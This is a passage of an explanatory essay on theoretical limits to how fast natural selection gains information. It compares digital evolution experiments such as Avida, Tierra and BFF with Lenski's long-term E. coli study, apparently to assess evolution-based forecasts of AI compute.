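Mathematicians have worked out how much information selection can add in a generation and how long it should take to solve certain problems, though nobody can calculate what an evolving population will produce. Their results bear on whether artificial selection could get 100,000 times as much from each FLOP as nature did, a question the forecasts left open.

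### One bit for each halving

Suppose a useful trait depends on ten genes, each with two equally common versions, and only one of the 1,024 combinations produces it. About one individual in 1,024 has the trait. Every individual leaves two identical offspring, and then half the offspring die. Even if every offspring that dies lacks the trait, the trait's share of the population can only double each generation, to one in 512, then one in 256, until everybody has it after ten generations. Selection has then settled ten yes-or-no choices in ten generations, so culling half the offspring supplies at most one bit of information per generation.

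Harsher culling supplies more bits per generation, but the number grows only logarithmically. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of sixteen children culled to two, which is three halvings and so three bits. More generally, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) puts the limit at about log2(*N*/2) bits per generation when each pair of parents has *N* offspring. All traits share this limit, so a population that is adapting to a new disease has fewer bits left for improving its brain. Worden supposes that brains received a tenth of a bit per generation. Over some 100 million generations of animals with brains, that comes to ten million bits, or just over a megabyte.

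Kimura reached similar rates by a different method in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely the same genes would be to arise by chance, and showed that this information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His standard value for that loss, 0.199, gives a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, and a total of around 10^8 bits since the start of the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago. For comparison, *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a self-described naive estimate of at least 49 megabytes, or 4 × 10^8 bits, for the human genome.

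None of these limits depends on population size. The maximum gain per generation is the same for a billion worms as for ten thousand, although the larger population waits less time for a useful mutation. If these limits were correct, most of the computation counted in the evolution anchor would have contributed very little, and an engineer could do without it.

### Recombination and the square root of the genome

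In 1999 the physicist David MacKay obtained a much higher figure by including sexual reproduction. His model genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains roughly one good bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √*G* with recombination.

A random genome of *G* = 10^8 functional bits has 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, or 5,000. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if the better half of the population survives, the survivors average about 4,000 more good bits than the population as a whole. Recombination then shuffles their genomes and restores the variation, so the next round of selection can make a similar gain. Progress slows only as bad bits become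 rare, and nearly all the bits are good after about 20,000 generations, compared with 50 million if selection added one good bit per generation.

The first generation stays within the one-bit limit. Its 4,000 extra good bits, spread over 10^8 positions, raise the chance of a good bit at each position only from 50% to 50.004%, which adds up to about half a bit of information over the whole genome. But the information grows with the square of the shift, and the chances at every position keep rising together, so the average over the 20,000 generations is about 5,000 bits per generation. This can exceed the limit because the doubling argument assumed that the winning combination already existed and only had to spread, while recombination assembles combinations that no individual had before.

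The calculation assumes that good and bad versions of each bit are both common at the start, that recombination mixes them freely, and that mutation does not undo the gains. The population must also be large, because each good bit raises its carrier's prospects by less than two parts in 10,000. In a population much smaller than 10,000, chance would outweigh selection. Most importantly, the effects of the bits must be additive.

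Worden calls this last assumption absurd. A protein's shape is nothing like a sum over its amino acids, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Worden's example is a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would almost never occur together by chance, so the organ has to evolve in, say, ten stages of four bits, each with a 2% advantage. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the whole organ takes about 1,300, at 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to make a stage spread faster.

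Sex can speed up evolution without making any one stage spread faster, though, because it lets many improvements spread at once. Worden's ten stages must happen in order, but a population can improve its eyes, gut and immune system at the same time, and recombination brings the improvements together. Multiplying their effects is not a problem if every factor is positive, because logarithms turn the product into a sum, but a factor of zero is a real problem. MacKay's rate applies where partial progress already raises fitness, and it may be far too optimistic for parts that are useless until they are all in place.

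### A limit of a bit or two per birth

A more general theorem accounts for both results. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define information as the degree to which selection has moved the odds of each outcome away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. If selection fixes *n* letters of DNA exactly, it has accumulated 2*n* bits. They proved that the gain per generation cannot exceed

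*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the size of the population, *k* is the number of parents that selection picks for each offspring (one or two), and *C* measures how much fitness varies. *C* is the average of *w* log2 *w*, where *w* is an individual's fitness relative to the mean. When half the population dies and the other half has twice the average number of offspring, *C* is exactly one bit. The limit is then not one bit per generation but *N* bits, or 2*N* with sex.

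A population gets near this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. If only carriers of one new variant reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, and the population gains just one bit per unit of cost, as under the old limit. Strong selection mostly makes a gene spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, under favourable conditions, a population of 10,000 could fill a tenth of the human genome with information in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong, and changes in selection could have reversed earlier gains.

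Dividing the limit by the number of births removes *N* and leaves *k* × *C*, which is one or two bits per birth when half the population dies. Natural evolution achieved far less. If each of Cotra's 10^21 nematodes lived for twelve days, there were about 10^31 births in 10^16 seconds, so Kimura's 10^8 bits come to 10^-23 bits per birth. That figure omits the adaptation of every other species, but counting ten million genomes instead of one still leaves a gap of sixteen orders of magnitude. The theorem therefore allows far more than the 100,000-fold improvement that the forecasts need, but it provides no method for achieving one.

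A population also has to keep what it has gained. In mammals, copying errors occur at a rate of about one per 10^8 letters of DNA per generation. If each harmful error must be removed by a death, selection can protect only about 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues found that weak selection with recombination also escapes this limit. In their simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, selection kept each gene only slightly away from even odds, by about 0.09 bits, but the genes together held 88 bits with very little selection. Without recombination, a population can maintain far less, so an engineer who copies only mutation and selection leaves out much of what lets a population gain and keep so much information.

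### The same algorithm on two landscapes

A population with nothing to select gains no information, even if the limit is one bit per birth. For example, an algorithm might store one string of *n* binary digits, flip a digit at random, and keep the new string unless it scores worse.

Suppose first that the score is the number of 1s. If *i* zeros remain, the chance of flipping one of them is *i*/*n*, so the next improvement takes *n*/*i* steps on average. Adding these waits, from *n* zeros down to the last one, gives *n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which is about *n* log *n*. For *n* = 100, the algorithm needs at most about 520 steps on average.

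If the fitness landscape has a single spike instead of a slope, so that one target string scores one and all others score zero, the algorithm wanders at random for about 2^*n* steps, or 1.3 × 10^30 for *n* = 100. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would solve the slope problem in half a microsecond and the spike problem in 40 trillion years.

Each problem has one best string out of 2^100, so each solution contains exactly 100 bits, and a limit on bits can't distinguish the two problems. Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could find a target only ten binary digits longer in the same time. Even if testing a string took a single FLOP, which is impossibly little, the whole evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP would only be enough to find a target of about 136 binary digits, or 17 bytes.

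Most real problems lie between these two. Suppose the string has reached a local peak, and the only better string differs from it in *k* particular digits, which must all change at once. An algorithm that flips one digit at a time will never cross the valley of worse strings between them. The usual version flips each digit independently with probability 1/*n*, and crosses in roughly 2.7 × *n*^*k* steps. With *n* = 100, a valley three digits wide takes about three million steps, or a few milliseconds at a billion steps a second. A valley ten digits wide takes about 8,000 years at the same speed.

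Biologists have worried about valleys since 1932, when Sewall Wright introduced the adaptive landscape (reviewed in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*). In complicated landscapes, getting stuck on a poor peak is probably the normal outcome. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* concludes that evolution is likely to end at a local maximum, drawing on models in which the number of level points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

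A higher mutation rate would help a population cross a fitness valley, but selection tends to lower it. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* reports that mutation rates usually evolve to low values on rugged landscapes, because most mutations are immediately harmful and the benefit of crossing a valley comes much later. Programmers saw the same failure when they let their algorithms evolve their own mutation rates. The method worked on toy problems but settled on poor rates on harder ones.

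### Deserts and mazes

Populations take much longer to find a distant target when the gene is long. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long a population takes to discover a new function, as opposed to improving an old one. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from any given target in about three-quarters of its positions. If a sequence must come closer than that before selection can act on it, the expected wait grows exponentially with the sequence's length, even if the function tolerates errors in half of its positions. Near the target, a random mutation is more likely to break a match than to make one, so without selection the population drifts away again.

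Chatterjee and colleagues then tested the obvious ways to speed up the search. Many populations searching in parallel will still fail if they start far from the target, unless their number also grows exponentially. Recombination shortens the wait by at most a factor proportional to the length of the sequence, so the wait remains exponential. Even exponentially many targets, scattered at random, need not be enough. The result on parallel search is the most troubling for the forecasts, since a larger computing budget buys more parallel search.

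The remedy that does work is to start close to the target repeatedly. When a cell accidentally duplicates a working gene, the spare copy can mutate freely, and if it yields nothing useful, another duplication supplies a new one. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters is two mutations away from a new function. The first mutation has a one in 1,500 chance of making either of the two changes needed, and the second has a one in 3,000 chance of making the other. About one copy in 4.5 million will therefore reach the new function in its first two mutations. Most of the others will never find it, but a large population can produce millions of copies.

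The speed of innovation depends on what a population already has. This fits the Avida experiments, in which self-replicating programs evolved a complex function only when simpler functions also earned rewards. Early progress in an artificial world is therefore a poor guide to later progress, because a population with few working parts has little to duplicate.

The exponential waiting times depend on the assumption that selection gives little or no guidance before the population reaches the target region. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the result to only some of the landscapes that slope towards the target. When fitness is the number of ones in a string, for example, the slope makes the problem easy. Some functions may also be common enough to appear in random sequences. Biochemists have found a working RNA enzyme in a pool of random sequences, though such finds become less likely as the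 required sequence gets longer.

A population can also fail to reach a fitness peak when no valley or flat stretch blocks its way. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that on some landscapes an uphill step is available almost everywhere, yet no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in feasible time. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes the interactions between genes as turning the mountain into a maze. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) explains that finding any local peak is intractable in general even when genes interact only in pairs, unless two classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different are the same. Even when interactions are sparse, every uphill route from some starting points can be exponentially long.

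A population that never reaches a fitness peak can keep improving, which is why Kaznatcheev connects hard landscapes with open-ended evolution. Intelligence doesn't require reaching a peak either, since humans are presumably not at one, and an engineer would be happy with a system well below a peak if it could think. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the endless improvements will include the ability to think.

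Results like these also describe the worst case, which may be rare in nature. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues this for proteins, which occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible sequences, unlike the contrived cases in hardness proofs. In a model of drug resistance, *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* found landscapes with many peaks, all of which could be reached by uphill steps from the original genotype, though the population might still not reach the best one.

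### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Valiant (2009) sought a theory that would separate what can evolve from what is too complex to evolve. He treats an organism as a rule that maps conditions to responses, such as which proteins a cell should make given the proteins already present. Each set of conditions has an ideal response, and selection compares variants by their average performance. A type of rule is evolvable if a population can get close to the ideal with a feasible population size and number of generations. "Feasible" means that both grow like a fixed power of the number of conditions rather than exponentially.

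Vitaly Feldman then proved that a type of rule is evolvable in this sense exactly when a certain restricted learner can learn it. The learner may propose any rule, but it finds out only the approximate fraction of answers the rule gets right, not which ones it gets wrong. Feldman and Valiant note that attempts to find some extra power in evolution, beyond that of learning, have not succeeded so far, though evolution's spectacular results make the search tempting.

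The restriction can slow selection greatly. Suppose that a cell has 100 genes and should respond when an odd number of the genes on some secret list are active. If conditions are random, a rule whose list is wrong by even one gene is right exactly half the time. All wrong lists therefore score the same, and selection must again search for a single target, this time among 2^100 possible lists. A learner with access to individual examples can find the list from a little over 100 of them by solving linear equations. Gradient descent also does poorly on this problem, but on ordinary problems it computes a direction for every parameter at once, and this advantage over random mutation tends to grow with the size of the network.

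Feldman's theorem matters for the recapitulation premise because it removes a reason to trust selection. If evolution is a weak form of learning, its success on Earth must be due to the problems it faced, the number of trials or luck, rather than to a special power in the method. However, biologists have little data to test the theory. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, built a genetic algorithm to simulate Valiant's model and described the framework as still largely untested.

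### Moving targets and flat ground

Most of these models assume a fixed fitness landscape. In nature, predators, parasites and climates keep changing it. A change can turn a peak into a slope, allowing a stuck population to adapt further, but it can also undo earlier gains. Hledík and colleagues' limit on accumulation allows selection to vary, but a limit can't show which of these effects is stronger.

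The models also use a fixed code to translate genes into traits. In nature, that code has itself evolved, so that one mutation can now lengthen all four limbs instead of each limb needing its own. A better code can put good designs next to each other in the landscape, removing the valley between them. The worst-case theorems apply to a given landscape, so they don't cover a population that can change its landscape by evolving a new code. But evolving a better code is itself a search, and nobody has shown that it is easy.

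Flat regions of the fitness landscape can also help. Many genotypes are equally fit, and those connected by mutations form a neutral network. A population can spread across this network without losing fitness until one of its members is a single mutation away from a fitter genotype. The result is long periods of stasis broken by sudden jumps, a pattern that *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* calls epochal evolution. It also occurs in populations of self-replicating programs. This makes the test of plotting complexity against births harder to interpret, because a population whose curve has been flat for a million generations may never improve or may be about to improve.

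### What a bit can buy

If Worden's estimate is right, the design of any animal's brain contains at most about ten million bits. Even at the old rate of one bit per generation, selection could supply them in ten million generations, which would take about four months at one generation per second. For a programmer trying to evolve a mind, the hard part is finding a fitness landscape on which selection can keep supplying useful bits, since the limit on information per generation is evidently not the obstacle.

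Bits also don't measure usefulness. Fixing a population's eye colour takes one bit, and so might fixing a gene that doubles the number of neurons. Worden estimates that human brains contain at most a few percent more design information than those of other primates, and thinks that most of the difference is extra circuitry of the same kind. If so, language and mathematics required only a small fraction of the bits in the human brain's design, and the great majority had already evolved in brains that could do neither. A genome can also specify a brain that learns, which takes in far more information during its life than its genes contain. An experiment might therefore produce something remarkable after gaining only a few bits, or nothing useful after gaining millions.

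## Laboratory populations: self-replicating programs compared with bacteria

The longest-running evolution experiment began on 24 February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started growing the gut bacterium *E. coli* in twelve flasks of dilute sugar solution. It is a good comparison for selection on computers because the bacteria, like most digital organisms, live in a small, simple environment, and researchers have counted their generations from the start.

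Every day, researchers move 1% of the liquid in each flask to a fresh one, where the cells multiply a hundredfold before they run out of glucose. That takes log2(100) doublings, or about 6.6 generations a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later. Barrick (2025), in *LTEE Updates*, reports 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025 and 82,500 that November. At the usual pace, the count should now be around 85,000.

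Each flask holds 10 millilitres, and *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports a final density of about 5 × 10^7 cells per millilitre, or 5 × 10^8 cells per flask. Since 99% of the cells are new each day, each flask has about 5 × 10^8 births a day, and the twelve together have about 6 × 10^9. That comes to roughly 7.5 × 10^13 births over 82,500 generations.

### Generations and births per day

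The best-known digital counterpart is Avida, in which programs copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. Moreno, Yang and colleagues report in *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024) that Avida, running on a single processor with a population of 10,000, completes about 20,000 generations and 200 million births a day.

They also ran a much larger population on a wafer-scale chip, a processor the size of a dinner plate with 850,000 cores that Cerebras makes for training neural networks. In the largest runs, 562,500 cores held 32 agents each and completed 17,688 generations a second. The paper reports quadrillions of births a day in its abstract and quintillions in its conclusion, but the measured rates work out to about 3 × 10^16, or tens of quadrillions. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) describes later runs on a newer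 chip, with 226.1 million agents and about 8,750 generations a second.

| Population | Generations per day | Births per day |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, one flask | 6.6 | 5 × 10^8 |
| *E. coli*, twelve flasks | 6.6 | 6 × 10^9 |
| Avida, one processor | 20,000 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2024 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2026 | 7.6 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^17 |

The last two rows scale up runs that lasted about one minute and ten minutes.

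Avida takes about four days to go through as many generations as Lenski's bacteria have in 37 years, and the chips take less than ten seconds. Lenski's bacteria could have reproduced faster, since *E. coli* with a continuous supply of food can go through about 72 generations a day, but that would hardly change the comparison.

Fast digital populations are usually small, which limits their total number of births. Avida has 200 million births a day, while one flask of bacteria has two and a half times as many if we count every cell division. Moreno and colleagues call the two similar because they use an effective population size of 30 million for the bacteria, which accounts for the random loss of 99% of the cells at each daily transfer.

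The 2026 chip produces births far faster than either. It takes 38 seconds to produce as many as all twelve flasks have since 1988. But its output is still tiny compared with nature's. Moreno and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10^30 living cells on Earth, nearly all of them bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. The chip would need 80 billion years, about six times the age of the universe, to produce that many births, and the estimate counts only cells alive now, not earlier generations.

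Animal birth rates are easier to match than bacterial ones. If each of Cotra's 10^21 nematodes lives for twelve days, about 8 × 10^19 are born each day, and five hundred of these chips could match that rate.

### What a birth costs

The agents on the chip are much simpler than worms, though. In the 2024 runs, each had a genome of 128 bits. A quarter of it stored the agent's fitness as a number, and the rest held a generation counter and markers for reconstructing the agent's ancestry. A mutation changed the fitness number by a random amount. The program filled each place in the next generation by drawing five agents at random and copying the one with the highest number. Selection can raise this number indefinitely without the agents gaining any function, so the return in functional complexity is zero by design. Moreno and colleagues wanted to test methods of tracking ancestry across hundreds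 of thousands of cores, which required only a dummy agent.

The programs' simplicity also explains their high birth counts. On the 2026 chip, each of 883,350 cores holds 256 agents and produces about 2.2 million births a second. At a typical clock rate of about a billion cycles a second, each birth takes fewer than 500 cycles. In Cotra's calculation, a nematode's nervous system performs about 10^10 FLOP in a twelve-day life, about twenty million times the cycle count for one of these births. Five hundred chips would match the worms' births, but matching the computation in their nervous systems would take about ten billion chips. These birth counts therefore can't be used as the measure of volume in a forecast that counts it in FLOP.

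Avida's organisms fall somewhere in between. A processor that produces 200 million of them a day uses about a million cycles on each. If the wafer-scale chip used as many, and if the programs fitted into the 48 kilobytes of memory on each core, it could still produce about 7 × 10^13 organisms a day, over ten thousand times as many as the twelve flasks. So a digital population can have organisms that do more than copy themselves and still outnumber any population in a laboratory.

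### Tierra's parasites

Some digital organisms are programs that copy themselves. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote in 1990, was a simulated computer with a language of about thirty instructions, chosen so that programs would usually still run after a mutation. Ray wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. He set the programs no tasks and did not score them. A scheduler gave each program turns on the processor, and a "reaper" deleted programs when the memory filled up.

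*The artificial life lesson*, an essay that draws on an interview with Ray, describes Tierra's first run without a crash. Within hours, some of the ancestor's descendants were only 45 instructions long. Parasites appeared that had lost their copying routine and used a neighbour's instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and hyper-parasites began to exploit the parasites. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats exploited those groups. Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened.

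This is a rich ecology to get from one short program, and Ray designed none of the relationships in it. But many of the adaptations were losses of code. The programs did nothing but copy themselves, so shorter ones took less time to reproduce, and a parasite could do without a copying routine only as long as its neighbours kept theirs. The community became more complicated even though many of its members became simpler. It is hard to say whether functional complexity rose at all, and nothing in Tierra was evolving towards solving any problem except how to reproduce at the expense of other programs.

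Tierra also seems to have stopped producing novelty. Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* reports that complexity and novelty in Tierra and similar systems "eventually plateau". The article gives no data, and researchers have since devised statistics to check such impressions. If the plateau is real, Tierra's return started high and fell close to zero, a pattern that would refute the recapitulation premise.

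Ray supplied a working replicator, a programming language that tolerated mutations, and competition for memory. Under those conditions, selection quickly produced replicators that exploited one another. This result does not show how a first replicator arises, or whether a population would evolve an ability unrelated to copying.

### Rewarding the steps to EQU

Researchers can test that last question in Avida, because its organisms can receive extra processor time for performing calculations. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it to study how a complex function called EQU evolves. EQU compares two binary digits and returns 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not.

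EQU is trivial for a person to define, but the organisms had only one logical instruction to build it from. This was NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise returns 1. With inputs A and B, five NANDs are enough:

1. NAND A with B, and call the result N.
2. NAND A with N.
3. NAND B with N.
4. NAND the results of steps 2 and 3. The answer is 1 if A and B differ, a function called XOR.
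5. NAND the result of step 4 with itself, which swaps 0 and 1. The answer is now EQU.

A program must also fetch the inputs, keep the intermediate results in the right places and output the answer, so many instructions have to work together. If only EQU is rewarded, a program that performs the first four steps correctly gets no more reward than one that performs none of them.

But some of the steps are functions in their own right: step 1 is NAND and step 4 is XOR. The experimenters therefore compared populations rewarded for simpler functions as well as EQU with populations rewarded for EQU alone. *The artificial life lesson* recounts that EQU evolved often in the first group and never in the second. Both groups had the same organisms, language and target, but the extra rewards gave the fitness landscape intermediate steps toward EQU instead of a single spike.

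Avida can record every birth, so the experimenters could trace a successful lineage back to the ancestor one mutation at a time. The first program to perform EQU usually differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but EQU also depended on many earlier ones, some of which had been harmful when they occurred. In the lineage they examined most closely, a harmful mutation came immediately before EQU appeared, and the program could no longer perform EQU when they reversed that mutation.

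A population can cross a narrow fitness valley, where a harmful mutation becomes useful only when combined with a second one, even if each line carrying the first mutation soon dies out. Suppose the harmful mutation cuts the average number of surviving offspring from one to one half. The first carrier will have half a child on average, a quarter of a grandchild and so on, so its line will total about two organisms, including the carrier. That gives a second mutation only about two chances to turn the loss into a gain. But a population of thousands keeps producing new carriers, and only one of their lines has to acquire the second mutation.

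The result is good evidence that selection can build a complex function without foresight. It is weaker evidence for the recapitulation premise, because the experimenters supplied the ancestor, the instructions and, above all, the rewards. They knew which simpler functions to reward because logicians worked out long ago how to build EQU, whereas nobody has a comparable list of functions to reward for evolving intelligence.

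This is less damaging because no particular simpler function was essential in the same experiment, so a designer does not need exactly the right list of functions to reward. A rich enough environment might even supply its own intermediate rewards, as nature presumably did, but the experiment does not show that a simulated environment would. In the populations rewarded only for EQU, programs also competed with each other, as in Tierra, and this competition did not lead them to EQU.

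### Eating citrate

The bacteria had no list of rewards, but their growth medium contained an unused food source, citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), a group of cells in one flask evolved the ability in 2003, after about 31,000 generations. The extra cells made the flask visibly cloudy. That population now reaches about four times the density of the others. None of the other eleven populations is known to have evolved the ability.

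By 2003, about 2.3 × 10^12 bacteria had been born in the flask, and about 2.8 × 10^13 in all twelve together. *E. coli* makes roughly one error per 10^10 letters of DNA it copies, so any particular single-letter change should occur about once every two months in each flask, or nearly 80 times per flask before the citrate eaters appeared. If a single common mutation had been enough, they would probably have appeared much earlier, so either the mutation was of a much rarer kind or it had to follow others.

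Zachary Blount, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, used the frozen samples to tell these explanations apart. He revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Later bacteria were more likely to evolve citrate use than early ones. If it had required only one very rare mutation, bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to evolve it. Some mutation had evidently prepared the population for citrate use thousands of generations before anyone could see a difference.

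The cells also started close to the target. They already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene stayed off when oxygen was present. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of the gene under the control of a switch that stays on. This fits the theory of Chatterjee and colleagues, in which populations can find new functions in reasonable time if duplication lets them start repeatedly from working parts. Because the cells already had the gene, the experiment is a poor model of how a protein for transporting citrate would evolve from nothing.

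Improving an old function seems to take far fewer births than evolving a new one. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* (Lee, Feist and colleagues, 2011) reports that *E. coli* selected for faster growth took about 1.6 × 10^11 cell divisions to reach a new, stable growth rate, which resulted from two to eight mutations. One of Lenski's flasks has that many births in less than a year. All twelve flasks together had almost 180 times as many before one of them produced citrate eaters. This ratio is based on a single event, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

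EQU evolved in Avida after far fewer births than citrate use did in the flasks. At 200 million births a day, Avida would take about 380 years to reach 2.8 × 10^13 births, and the EQU experiment did not take that long. So if EQU and citrate use count as comparable achievements, the return per birth was much higher in Avida.

That assumption is doubtful, because EQU is a five-step calculation for which the experimenters laid out the steps, while citrate use is a change to the metabolism of a living cell. The two populations also differ in how often a birth tests something new. With a genome of about 4.6 million letters and one error per 10^10 letters, only about one *E. coli* birth in two thousand involves any new mutation. Experimenters can set the mutation rate much higher in a digital population, so far more births test something new. Lee and colleagues obtained a similar benefit with bacteria,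 which adapted faster when they lived with a low dose of a chemical that causes mutations.

In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski describes the evolution of his bacteria as strictly asexual, with spontaneous mutations as the only source of variation. Their lack of recombination was a further disadvantage, because recombination greatly raises the limit on how much information a population can gain. Comparing digital populations with these bacteria may therefore make the digital populations look better than they are.

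The bacteria, however, have kept improving for over three decades in a nearly constant environment. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* describes a study of the first 50,000 generations that tested whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. The measurements closely followed a power law, a curve that becomes less steep but never levels off. One flask has also contained two distinct lineages for tens of thousands of generations, which surprised researchers who had expected one lineage to take over in such a simple environment. Higher fitness does not necessarily mean greater complexity, since a cell can grow faster by losing functions it no longer needs.

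Lenski did much less to direct selection than the experimenters with Avida did. He chose a food and a schedule, and did not reward any intermediate step. But he started with far more, because his cells already had billions of years of evolution behind them. A programmer who hopes to repeat evolution has to find another source for the working parts those cells had inherited.

### Replicators from random code

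Both Tierra and Avida start with a replicator written by a person. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in an extended version of a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. In this version, BFF, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, or control a loop. Most other bytes do nothing.

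In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it for a limited number of steps and cuts it in half. Code and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. There is no fitness function, but selection begins once a program happens to copy itself over its partner, leaving two copies for the next round.

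In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers could detect a takeover because a soup full of copies compresses well, whereas random bytes do not. To find out where the replicators came from, they stopped the runs after 128 rounds. Replicators had taken over only three soups in 1,000 by then, which suggests that few successful replicators were there from the start. When the researchers removed background mutation and fixed the order of the pairings, replicators took over more often, in about half of the runs. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another, and that random initialisation and mutation played a minor part.

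In July 2026 some of the same researchers revised that account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that checks whether an individual program reliably copies itself, which let them distinguish a replicator's first appearance from its takeover of the soup. They compared program interaction with random program generation by counting how many programs they had to test, on average, to find one replicator.

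| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with the byte frequencies seen in soups | 1,700,000 |
| Random, half instructions and half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps by making it easier to set two pointers exactly one program-length apart, ready for copying. With that adjustment, blind sampling found replicators about fifty times faster than the soup did.

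Interaction does better in a fairer comparison, with mutation instead of random sampling. Random sampling replaces whole programs, whereas interaction changes only one or two bytes in a hundred at a time. When Knierim and colleagues mutated one byte in a hundred, with all bytes equally likely, they had to test 440 million programs per replicator, nearly ninety times as many as with interaction. Mutation did better than interaction only after they chose better byte frequencies, which lowered the figure to about a million. That choice used a very small amount of knowledge from outside the system, namely that half of the bytes should be instructions.

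They concluded that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search and is a poor model of biological recombination. Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because programs that never meet cannot copy themselves over one another. When the researchers blocked most of the copying that joins separate pieces of code into longer ones, replicators still appeared but no longer spread through the soup.

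Older work also produced self-replicators that nobody designed, so they are less novel than the excitement about the 2024 paper might suggest. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel between BFF and the much earlier experiments of Nils Barricelli, in which self-replicating patterns of numbers formed from simple local rules.

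Whether self-replicating programs appear depends heavily on the programming language. One random BFF program in 29 million is a replicator, so an ordinary computer can easily find one by chance. In a variant of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Neither version produced a replicator from random code, even after billions of executions, although replicators often took over quickly if the researchers planted one.

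If only one 25-byte program worked, a blind search would have to find a particular string of 200 bits, and the computation in the whole evolution anchor would be enough for only about 136. Many different 25-byte programs might work, so the real odds are probably better. Both languages can in principle express any computation, yet the choice between them determined whether selection started. The experiments therefore show that the first replicator can be easy to find if somebody picks a suitable language, but we don't know which of these languages early chemistry resembled.

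In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs on a grid started as random code and evolved both to copy themselves and to solve polynomial tasks, from linear to cubic. Over a million rounds, the two abilities consistently appeared together. The system has no built-in copying, but it lets programs that solve their local task interact more often. A replicator that solves its task therefore has more chances to spread, while a solver that can't replicate is soon overwritten.

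This experiment goes further than Avida in one respect, since nobody wrote the ancestor. But the experimenters still chose the language, the tasks and the link between solving a task and meeting other programs, so it does not show selection inventing the tasks. A cubic polynomial is also a modest result for a million rounds.

### Would larger populations help?

Some researchers blame the plateau on a shortage of computing power. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* argues that limits on scale have held artificial life back, and cites neural networks as an encouraging precedent. They were a versatile but minor technique for years, until faster hardware and larger datasets transformed what they could do. Perhaps digital organisms need a similar increase in scale, and ecologies or multicellular bodies will appear only in populations far larger than anyone has tried.

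This is possible, and the birth counts explain why people take it seriously. A few thousand programs are a tiny population by biological standards, and small populations lose many useful variants by chance. But the analogy with neural networks is imperfect, because they already had a training method that improved them step by step before they ran on faster hardware. A digital population that has run out of useful variants will not necessarily find more if it grows, especially when selection doesn't reward intermediate steps toward a function such as EQU.

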